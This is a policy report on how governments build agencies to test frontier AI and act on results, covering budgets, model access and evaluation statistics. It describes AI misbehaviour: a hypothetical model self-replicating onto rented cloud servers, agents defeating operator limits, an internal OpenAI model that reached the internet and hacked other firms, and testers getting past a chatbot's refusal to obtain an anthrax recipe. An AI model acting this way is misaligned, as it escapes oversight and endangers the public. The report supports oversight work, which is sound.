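# Government institutional capacity for assessing and responding to advanced AI risks

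## What governments need to be able to do

To manage the risks of advanced AI, a government has to be able to find out whether a system is dangerous and respond if it is. Assessing systems requires technical staff who can examine frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. To respond, the government also needs officials with legal powers, emergency plans and working contacts in other countries.

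Many governments have dedicated systems for reviewing medicines and cars, but The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), noted that they have largely built nothing comparable for AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. Sunak told the newspaper that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework," but they still hold most of the information about their own models.

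### The threats

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) uses four classes of severe threat: cyberattack, biological attack, loss of control and concentration of power. Chemical weapons belong with biological ones, and hostile use by another state is relevant to all four classes.

- AI-assisted cyberattack: a model finds weaknesses in software, or carries out an intrusion that would otherwise need skilled people. In spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need.
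- AI-assisted biological or chemical attack: a model helps someone make or spread a pathogen or poison. AISI's testers got a chatbot that had first refused to give them a recipe for anthrax. A recipe is not yet a weapon, since the attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.
- Loss of control over autonomous systems: an AI system does things its operators did not ask for and cannot easily stop. US agencies use the term "control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that defeat the limits its operator set, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains.
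- Illegitimate concentration of power: a small group uses AI to take or keep power to which it has no lawful claim. The group may sit inside a company or inside the government itself, so a plan that relies on the government to respond may fail here.
- A rival state's use of any of these: another government attacks with AI, or loses control of a system whose effects cross the border. Nobody can send an inspector into that country without its consent.

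### The chain of work

The same six steps apply to each threat. Someone has to observe that a dangerous model exists or that something has gone wrong, test what the system can do, judge how serious the result is, decide on a response, act, and check whether the action worked.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They argue that just imagining this happening today raises practical questions about who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom officials should consult, and which legal powers they would use to stop it.

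Suppose the developer notices and calls the testing agency. Its staff examine the model and conclude that it can keep itself running and rent more machines. Advisers judge this serious, and a minister decides that the workload must stop. If no law lets an official order a cloud company to shut down a customer, and the company hesitates because of its contract, the copy keeps running even though everyone in government is well informed. If the minister has the legal power but the government skips the last step, the company shuts down the machines it knows about, nobody looks for a second copy at another provider, and the government stands down too early.

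How much a gap in one capability undermines the others depends on the threat. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a set of scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. Biological scenarios needed few, probably because older institutions, such as public health services, already do part of the work. The research team did the ratings itself, with at most two raters for each, and treats the results as tentative. The ratings are more useful as an illustration of how capabilities depend on one another than as a measurement of it.

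### Capacity, capability and authority

Discussions of government readiness often conflate capability, capacity and authority. A *capability* is a specific action a government can take in response to a threat, such as ordering a data centre to stop a workload. Mengesha and colleagues write each capability as a function paired with a target ("contain" with "compute", for example) so that planners cannot list a general quality such as "expertise". *Capacity* is the people, money, equipment, information and procedures a government needs to carry out those actions. *Authority* is the legal power to demand information, give an order or impose a penalty.

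A government can have considerable capacity and capability to test AI models but little authority over the companies that develop them. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public supercomputers, and access to leading models before companies release them. But the institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models, according to The New York Times. It therefore depends on developers' willingness to cooperate. When its testers break a model's safeguards, they tell the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the testers.

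Regulators need technical expertise as well as legal authority. A regulator that can fine a developer but employs nobody able to understand a test report has no way to know when a fine is warranted.

### Whom a government can reach

*Enforcement* means making people and organizations within a government's jurisdiction follow a rule, through inspections, orders or penalties. It reaches domestic developers, cloud companies and criminals, and foreign companies to the extent that they do business in the country. *Leverage* is the ability to change another party's conduct by granting or withholding something it needs, such as chips, market access or contracts. It reaches anyone who needs that thing, at home or abroad, but weakens once they can get it elsewhere. *Diplomacy* means making and maintaining understandings with other states through talks, exchanges of information and agreements. It reaches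 governments directly, and foreign companies only through their governments.

These capabilities overlap in practice. An export control on chips gives a government leverage over foreign buyers, but only if it enforces the control against its own sellers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties criticised how the Trump administration had policed chip sales to China. One allegation was that a Singapore-based data-centre company had helped to supply restricted chips to Chinese users. If that is true, the control kept fewer chips from China than Washington believed.

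None of the three reaches people who run open-weight models on private hardware, at least until someone identifies them. Anyone can download such a model, because its developer has published its parameters, and run it without a contract, licence or account that a government could cut off.

### The main institutions

Governments have tended to put technical expertise and legal authority in different bodies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models. By October 2026, official guidance was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) for what is apparently the same organization.

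Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", those that meet a classified threshold of cyber capability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also decline, because the President expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

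The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

China also divides the work, between a regulator that writes binding rules and institutes that do research. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, human-like chatbots and the labelling of synthetic content.

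| Institution | Role | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models before and after release; informs ministers and allied governments | No regulatory power; developers grant access voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Evaluates models and develops voluntary standards and guidance | Cannot compel a test or block a release |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Its Director designates covered frontier models | Can designate a model; Order 14409 gives it no power to demand access |
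| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, within the European Commission | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine providers |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Runs export controls on advanced chips and related technology | Can refuse licences and penalise violators |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and applies rules for AI services offered to the public | Can require safety assessments and order services to suspend |
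| Chinese safety institutes, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research risks and build safety benchmarks | No power to make or enforce rules |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Links national testing agencies for joint tests and shared methods | None; members cooperate by choice |

### How prepared 24 countries are

The broadest recent comparison comes from the same World Internet Conference report, published in November 2026. The report assesses the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. It uses public documents up to 31 August 2026 and excludes military uses of AI.

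The framework has six dimensions:

- institutions: the laws, standards, agencies and resources a country has in place;
- technical evaluation: its ability to research risks, test models and control their deployment;
- verification: disclosure by developers, incident reporting and independent checks;
- monitoring and response: spotting warning signs and handling emergencies;
- accountability: who answers for what, including for AI agents, supply chains and open models;
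- international coordination: work with other countries, along with training and public information.

These contain 22 indicators, which rest on 130 yes-or-no facts. For each fact, the researchers looked for a law, an official notice or another primary source. They then put each country in one of five tiers on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Fixed conditions determine the tier, so a country cannot make up for a missing essential with minor points. The researchers describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

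For incident reporting, for example, a country reaches tier A if it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a public record since 2024 of an authority receiving or handling a specific case. A country with only the channel or only the legal duty gets a B. Tier S also requires formal arrangements for passing the information on, plus either coverage of near-misses or an official response to incidents listed in public databases. Six of the 24 countries reached S or A.

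Countries did best on institutions and organization, where 51% of scores fell in the top two tiers. Monitoring and response followed at 44%, and international coordination at 41%. The weakest areas were verification (36%), technical evaluation (34%) and accountability (27%). With so few countries, the gap between verification and technical evaluation reflects only a handful of scores and is weak evidence of a real difference.

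Governments were better at monitoring AI risks than at intervening to stop them. Sixteen countries could monitor risk signals, but about 40% had stable arrangements for responding to incidents. Only five reached the top tiers for controls on deployment, such as the power to suspend or withdraw a system, and seven had stable arrangements for warning other countries and running joint exercises with them. Sixteen had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only seven had them for staffing, funding and implementing AI governance, which belong to the same high-scoring dimension.

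High-income countries scored higher overall. According to the Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident*, Zeng Yi, one of the report's two leaders, had already said this at a Conference seminar in July. Evidence collection ended several weeks later.

The source has interests of its own. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the government of Zhejiang province founded the World Internet Conference in 2014 as an annual summit in Wuzhen, and in 2022 it became an international organisation based in Beijing. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening keynote at the 2026 summit (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*). Zeng, one of the study's two leaders, heads the Beijing institute in the table above and so belongs to one of the national systems the study assesses. The other leader, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge, and the contributors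 include staff of Chinese technology companies and of Western research and standards bodies. The study states that it does not represent any official position. It gives no overall scores or rankings, but it publishes its criteria so that others can repeat the assessment and challenge the results.

### What a desk review cannot show

A "No" in the assessment means that the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement in the sources they searched, and they acknowledge that one may still exist. The assessment therefore misses secret work, and there is a good deal of it in this field. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

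A "Yes" also gives limited information. One of the 130 facts is whether a country has established a national AI safety institute. The United States would get a "Yes" because its centre still exists, but in November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which draws on the same Associated Press reporting.

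Some of the scoring rules can understate a country's capacity. General cybersecurity and data-protection laws do not count unless they explicitly mention AI. This probably understates how well some countries would cope with an AI-assisted cyberattack, since police and network-defence teams would respond under the ordinary law whatever tools the attacker had used. The top two tiers for deployment controls also require a regulator to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. This sensibly avoids rewarding powers that exist only on paper, but it also keeps a country out of those tiers if it has had no occasion to use its powers.

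The documents also can't show how quickly or skillfully authorities act. A public notice may prove that an authority handled an incident, but not whether it learned of the problem within an hour or a month, or how many similar cases it missed. Officials could find out by running a timed exercise with a developer and a cloud company.

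## Building an agency that can test advanced AI

A testing agency is a public body with technical staff who evaluate frontier models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and officials use the results to judge risk. The agency needs a mandate, money, staff, secure computers and access to the models. A shortage of one can waste the others. A well-funded agency can't recruit if civil service pay is far below what AI companies offer, and its computers are of little use if developers won't share their models.

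### Mandate

A government can set up a testing agency by executive decision or by statute. The UK and the United States both did it by executive decision. The UK's AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US centre started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and refocused it on national security risks and foreign AI. The centre has since been renamed CAISSI, according to ABC News.

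CAISI rests on executive decisions, which are quick to make and easy to reverse. No statute sets out its duties, and neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to listen to its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, and the added stability might help it recruit. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would mostly confirm what CAISI already does, so developers could still refuse to work with it.

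The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three, because the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models whether or not the developer agrees. But legislation takes time. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force in 2024.

The mandate also determines what the agency spends its money on. AISI tests models, briefs governments, and researches ways to make AI safer, with more than £15 million for outside grants. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a long list of tasks for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, sorts these into four kinds of work: bringing AI expertise into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring new models at home and abroad, and sharing the findings with industry and other countries.

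*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that uses mid-2025 figures, sets out a more ambitious plan for an enlarged centre called "CAISI+". As well as testing models, the centre would research how to make AI reliable and warn the President directly of severe threats.

### Money

AISI has £66 million a year. In October 2026 the UK government promised it another £120 million but did not say over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over four years, that would add £30 million a year, nearly half the present budget. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* also says AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025. This is probably a multi-year settlement that includes the annual £66 million, since it equals a little over three and a half years of funding at that rate.

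CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. Up to $10 million came from Congress. The other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies.

Comparisons with the UK differ partly because some leave out the loan. Transformer counts it and reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. ABC News reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's funding. Both ratios imply a UK budget of roughly $80–90 million. The gap is much wider relative to total government spending. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK on that measure.

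There are several ways to give CAISI more money:

- The President asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. Of this, $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad.
- The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would authorise $20 million. Members wanted more, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee had set. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress still has to appropriate the money.
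- The Commerce Department could move money itself. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible, and the department has a fund for one-off expenses. Such transfers are quick, but they take money from other work and a later secretary can stop them.
- Congress could create a NIST Foundation to collect money from companies and philanthropies. The Institute for Progress has fellowships and partnerships in mind. It would be a poor way to pay for evaluations, because some of the donors could be companies whose models CAISI tests.

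### Staff and pay

Staff account for most of the cost of testing. Besides running benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, testers have to build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. They try several versions of it because a model may fail with one and succeed with another. Then they read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

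According to Transformer, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a total workforce more than three times the size of CAISI's. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

US pay rules make this kind of recruitment difficult. Most federal employees are on a pay scale called the General Schedule, whose top grade, GS-15, paid up to $195,200 in Washington in 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, adds benefits and other costs to that salary and budgets about $350,000 per employee. It expects senior researchers and team leaders to need salaries above the GS-15 maximum.

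CAISI has legal ways to recruit specialists and pay them more. NIST can create special senior and scientific posts, and agencies can hire some specialists through the "excepted service", outside the usual competitive process. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests direct hiring and retention bonuses. CAISI can temporarily borrow staff from other agencies or bring in outsiders, but neither will build a permanent team.

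The EU AI Office has a similar problem, since its staff are Commission employees and the Commission's pay grades were not designed to compete with salaries at AI companies.

Researchers take jobs for reasons besides pay. Transformer reports that CAISI, though small, is known for having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. But the centre has also lost staff, and higher pay would not protect recruits from the kind of uncertainty created when, in 2026, the White House removed a new director after four days.

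### Secure computing

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Testers can learn a lot by sending prompts to a model on the developer's computers. But they need either the model's weights or a good deal of help from the developer to study what happens inside the model, or to retrain it and see what someone who stole it could make it do. Remote testing may also reveal the test questions to the developer, which is a serious problem if they draw on nuclear weapons secrets.

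Holding model weights makes the agency a target. A foreign intelligence service that breaks in can steal a finished model without paying to train it, and an agency that tests several developers' models may hold more than one at a time. The Federation of American Scientists adds that storing secret test material alongside the models would give attackers another reason to break in.

The memo therefore recommends two sets of computers. The most sensitive tests would run at an air-gapped site, with no connection to outside networks. The site would have to withstand attacks by hostile states and meet Security Level 5, the highest level in a scheme from RAND, a US research organization. Less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

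Building the secure site would be difficult. The memo cites a claim by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough, so the government would have to pay for new security research as well as construction. If the site proved impossible to build or came too late, the centre could not safely hold model weights, which would rule out many tests.

The memo cites other researchers' estimate that a secure testing cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Testing takes far less computing than training, but 128 chips may be too few for a centre that tests several large models at once or runs AI agents on long tasks many times.

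The UK's AISI uses public supercomputers that belong to a programme worth more than £1.5 billion, so it avoids the cost of building its own. However, a machine shared by many researchers is not necessarily a safe place for a company's unreleased model.

### What an enlarged CAISI would cost

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything in the AI Action Plan that relates to readiness for advanced AI. In a later report, from August 2026, the Institute for Progress gives the matching staff number, 184. With these figures it is possible to rebuild the budget:

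1. 184 employees at about $350,000 each cost $64 million.
2. Another 10% for overheads brings the total to $71 million.
3. Contracts and grants, at 10% of that total, add $7 million.
4. Computing, at 8%, adds a little under $6 million.

The total is $84 million and depends mostly on staff numbers, because the other items are percentages of the pay bill. If CAISI could do the work with 150 people, the cost would fall to about $68 million. If it had to pay an average of $450,000 per employee to compete with industry, the full team would cost about $107 million.

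The think tank also priced a smaller version at $26 million, close to the President's request. By the same arithmetic, this would pay for a little under 60 people. They could run basic evaluations and core tests of new American and foreign models, but would have little time to work with industry or other countries.

The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set the centre up.

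| | Institute for Progress, smaller version | Institute for Progress, full version | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $26 million | $84 million | $67–155 million |
| Set-up cost | None included | None included | $155–275 million |
| Staff | A little under 60 (calculated from the budget) | 184 in total | 80–150 technical staff |
| Computing | Small share of the annual budget | Just under $6 million a year | Secure site with 128–512 chips, plus shared computers |
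| Main work | Basic evaluations and standards | All the readiness tasks in the AI Action Plan | Evaluations, emergency warnings and safety research |

The biggest difference is the secure site, for which the Institute for Progress includes no construction costs. Its computing budget makes sense only if CAISI rents or borrows computers, or tests models on the developers' own. In its August report, the institute treats a government facility for protecting model weights as a separate project involving several agencies.

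This probably also explains much of the gap in annual costs. At $350,000 each, 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $28–53 million, less than half of the Federation's figure at both ends of the range. The rest would have to cover support staff, site operations, research and emergency work.

In its plan, the Institute for Progress expects other departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it leaves most testing of general abilities to industry, whereas the Federation wants a centre that can assess an emergency itself.

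Spread over ten years, the Federation's set-up cost adds about $16–28 million a year, bringing its annual total to roughly $83–183 million. The low end is almost the same as the Institute for Progress's estimate, and the high end is more than twice that estimate. The America First Policy Institute recommended $50–100 million a year.

These figures don't show how much testing would improve with each extra million dollars. The Institute for Progress consulted evaluation organizations and compared its plan with staffing at AISI and similar bodies, which is a reasonable check on cost but not on results. It also campaigns for a larger CAISI. By August, it was calling $84 million a minimum, because a government response to AI systems that automate AI research would need considerably more.

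Even with funding, the centre would take time to build. Under the Federation of American Scientists' schedule, it would borrow classified computers in the first six months, arrange special hiring powers in the next six, and recruit its technical staff in months 12 to 18. It would start building its secure site only in those last six months, so it would depend on borrowed computers for its first sensitive tests.

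### Access to models

CAISI gets access to developers' models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. Between them, the agreements allow CAISI to test unreleased models, to use versions with reduced safeguards and to work in classified settings.

If testers find a problem before release, the developer can still fix it or delay the launch. Testing with reduced safeguards helps measure what the model can do, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to help an attacker who finds a way around the refusals. In a classified setting, officials can compare the model's answers with secret information and judge whether those answers would help someone build a weapon.

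In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. The agreements may still be in effect. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing of frontier models was continuing.

A government can arrange voluntary access without waiting for a law or fighting a company in court, and a developer that trusts the testers may show them more than a law would require. The AI Security Institute says that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. But The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. Both accounts can be true if companies explain their general approach but withhold the details.

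The drawback is that the developer controls the terms. It can offer the model only a few days before launch, leaving little time for long tests, or provide a version that differs from the one it releases. It can also end the arrangement, so testers may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result even if nobody asks them to hold back.

Agreements that focus on releases can also miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that a model it was using internally had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. A test shortly before public release would have come too late. The Institute for Progress proposes that CAISI place staff inside AI companies, where they could follow major research projects and internal use. They would learn much more than outside testers, but they would still be there by invitation and might grow reluctant to criticise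 the people they work beside.

One agency's access to a model does not guarantee access for others. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, but according to the Institute for Progress, it still could not use Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, weeks after Anthropic released it.

An agency can test advanced AI well without compulsory powers. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable. Both AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary access, but the documents list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger staff and budget may be part of the reason. But the companies chose what to include, and CAISI may have reported findings that the companies could not publish.

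CAISI can download an open-weight model, including a foreign one, and test it for as long as it likes without an agreement with the developer. It may therefore have more freedom to test a rival country's open model than an American company's closed one.

The alternative is a legal right of access, as in the EU. The Federation of American Scientists asks only that the White House review existing powers and tell Congress whether CAISI needs new ones, such as a right to demand documents or to obtain models for safety tests. Compulsory access would give the agency recourse when a company refuses, but the agency would still need staff who know what to ask for.

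### Using outside evaluators

A government might save money by buying evaluations from private companies and non-profit groups. These organizations already have specialists and can pay them above the federal pay scale, and the government could hire the organizations for one project at a time.

There is some evidence that this works. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and published in 2026. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got around half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it.

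These are Scale's own results, and the company has a commercial interest in evaluation. CAISI also took part, so the project shows that an outside firm can help a testing agency, but not that it can replace one.

Secrecy is one argument for keeping the work in government. People who design tests around weapons secrets need security clearances and approved places to work. Contractors can obtain both, but a company that builds a secure site and employs cleared specialists will pass the cost on to the government, which reduces any savings from contracting.

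The government also needs tests that developers have never seen. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the general ability the test should measure. Outside firms can write secret questions too, but if a firm also sells training data or advice to AI developers, the government has to make sure the questions don't leak.

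Independence is a harder problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims depend on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they have chosen. That is too broad, since AISI also tests models, but the concern about vendors is sound because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid bad news. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators, help fund them and assign them to audits, so developers could no longer pick their own.

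Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would instead license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to use one but would not have to follow its recommendations.

Government testers are not automatically independent either. Some critics worried that CAISI's findings could be softened to suit the technology industry now that its officials answer informally to the White House, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. The news website The Information reported a plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Outside evaluators who can publish their own results would make it harder to suppress an unwelcome finding.

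The best arrangement is probably for outside groups to run general tests and check the government's work, while the agency keeps the classified tests and enough expertise to recognise a poor evaluation when it buys one. This would save less money than it might appear. The Institute for Progress still estimates a cost of $84 million a year, even though its plan already leaves most general testing to industry and sets aside money for contractors.

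## Turning test results into a judgement officials can act on

Officials need to know what a testing agency's results mean for the decision they have to make. To work that out, testers state the threat, choose tasks that represent it, draw out the model's full ability and compare the result with a threshold. They also report how uncertain the result is and what new evidence would change their conclusion.

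AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, are a good worked example. The institute published results in April, and again in May after Anthropic gave it a later version of the model.

### Stating the threat

"Cyber risk" is too vague to test. A usable statement of the risk names the attacker, the target and the model's role. The threat closest to AISI's exercise is an attacker who already has access to a small, weakly defended company's network and directs a model to take it over. A result that bears on this threat may be little help in judging the risk of an attack on a bank whose security team watches its network all day.

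### Choosing the tasks

One of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) two kinds of cyber test is the "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines.

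AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, the attacker must explore the network, steal passwords or other credentials, and move from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones.

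The simulation is easier than many real targets. Nobody defends the network, it lacks common security tools, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

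Failures need equally careful reading. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which covers attacks on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. That result would not have justified telling officials that the model could not attack industrial systems, and the later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

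### Drawing out the model's full ability

A determined attacker will give a model good tools and plenty of time, so testers have to do the same, which they call elicitation. In the original tests on The Last Ones, the model ran as an agent that alternated between reasoning and action, with a standard set of hacking tools. The software compressed older parts of the agent's record so that the agent could keep working through a long attempt.

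Test results also depend on the budget, which is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A criminal group or a foreign government could use more tokens, so the results are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

For comparisons over time, AISI uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens on a separate set of shorter tasks. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Officials can use scores from these tasks to follow the trend, but not to judge the worst an attacker could achieve.

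### Comparing the result with a threshold

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a stated action is due. If officials choose the level after seeing the result, supporters and opponents of releasing the model can each argue for the level that suits them.

AISI's two reports compare models' results on The Last Ones but set no threshold. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The ranking shows which model is stronger but not whether either is too dangerous to release.

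Suppose a government required a further review of any model that completed the attack at least once in ten attempts. The rule would catch a model with a true success rate of 26% about 95% of the time, but one with a rate of 7% only about half the time. If the government required at least three completions instead, the rule would miss a model with a true rate of 30% nearly four times in ten. Officials should decide with the testers how strict to make the rule, because that determines which mistakes they risk.

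Some laws and bills set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations and the draft Great American AI Act uses 10²⁶ (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers can predict this number before they start training, which they can't do with the results of capability tests. But better algorithms let them build a stronger model with less computing, and further training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold. De Mooy therefore treats computing as a way to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities.

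### Reporting the uncertainty

The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the model usually completes it or seldom does. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a 65% success rate would succeed three or fewer times only about 2.5% of the time.

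The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that the later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so it overlaps a great deal with the earlier version's interval.

Fisher's exact test compares the two versions more directly. Together they finished nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally able, dividing those nine successes at random between the two groups of ten would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference reliable. AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

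The later version was probably stronger, but the evidence for that comes mainly from elsewhere. It completed Cooling Tower, which the first version could not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes the later version as much stronger, and explains that people had disagreed about the model partly because they were discussing different versions. A report to officials should therefore identify the exact version tested.

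The success rate hardly matters for some decisions. If officials only need to know whether the model can carry out the whole attack, one genuine success proves that it can, despite the seven failures. Testers only have to check that the model did the work and didn't exploit a fault in the simulation.

The success rate matters more when officials want to know how much damage attackers could do. Even at a 7% success rate, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 50% chance of taking over at least one. The chance could be lower against defended networks, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

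One success shows that a model can do a task, but no number of failures shows with the same certainty that it can't. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%, using the same 95% method. Testers can fairly report that they did not see the model do the task, but not that it is unable to.

A good report also lists the evidence that would change its conclusion. The most useful new evidence would come from tests on networks with active defenders. AISI plans simulations with monitoring, security software on each machine and a live response to intrusions. If a model completed one of these, the threat would extend to companies with reasonable security. If strong models kept failing even with large budgets, officials would have more reason to rely on ordinary defences. A new version of the model or better tools would be a reason to repeat the test.

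### From a probability to a decision

Officials also need to know how likely a model is to be dangerous and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are not estimates for any real model.

Suppose that 5% of the models an agency tests are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

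| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not dangerous | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, so a model that sets off an alarm has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30. The test is fairly good, but the chance is low because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

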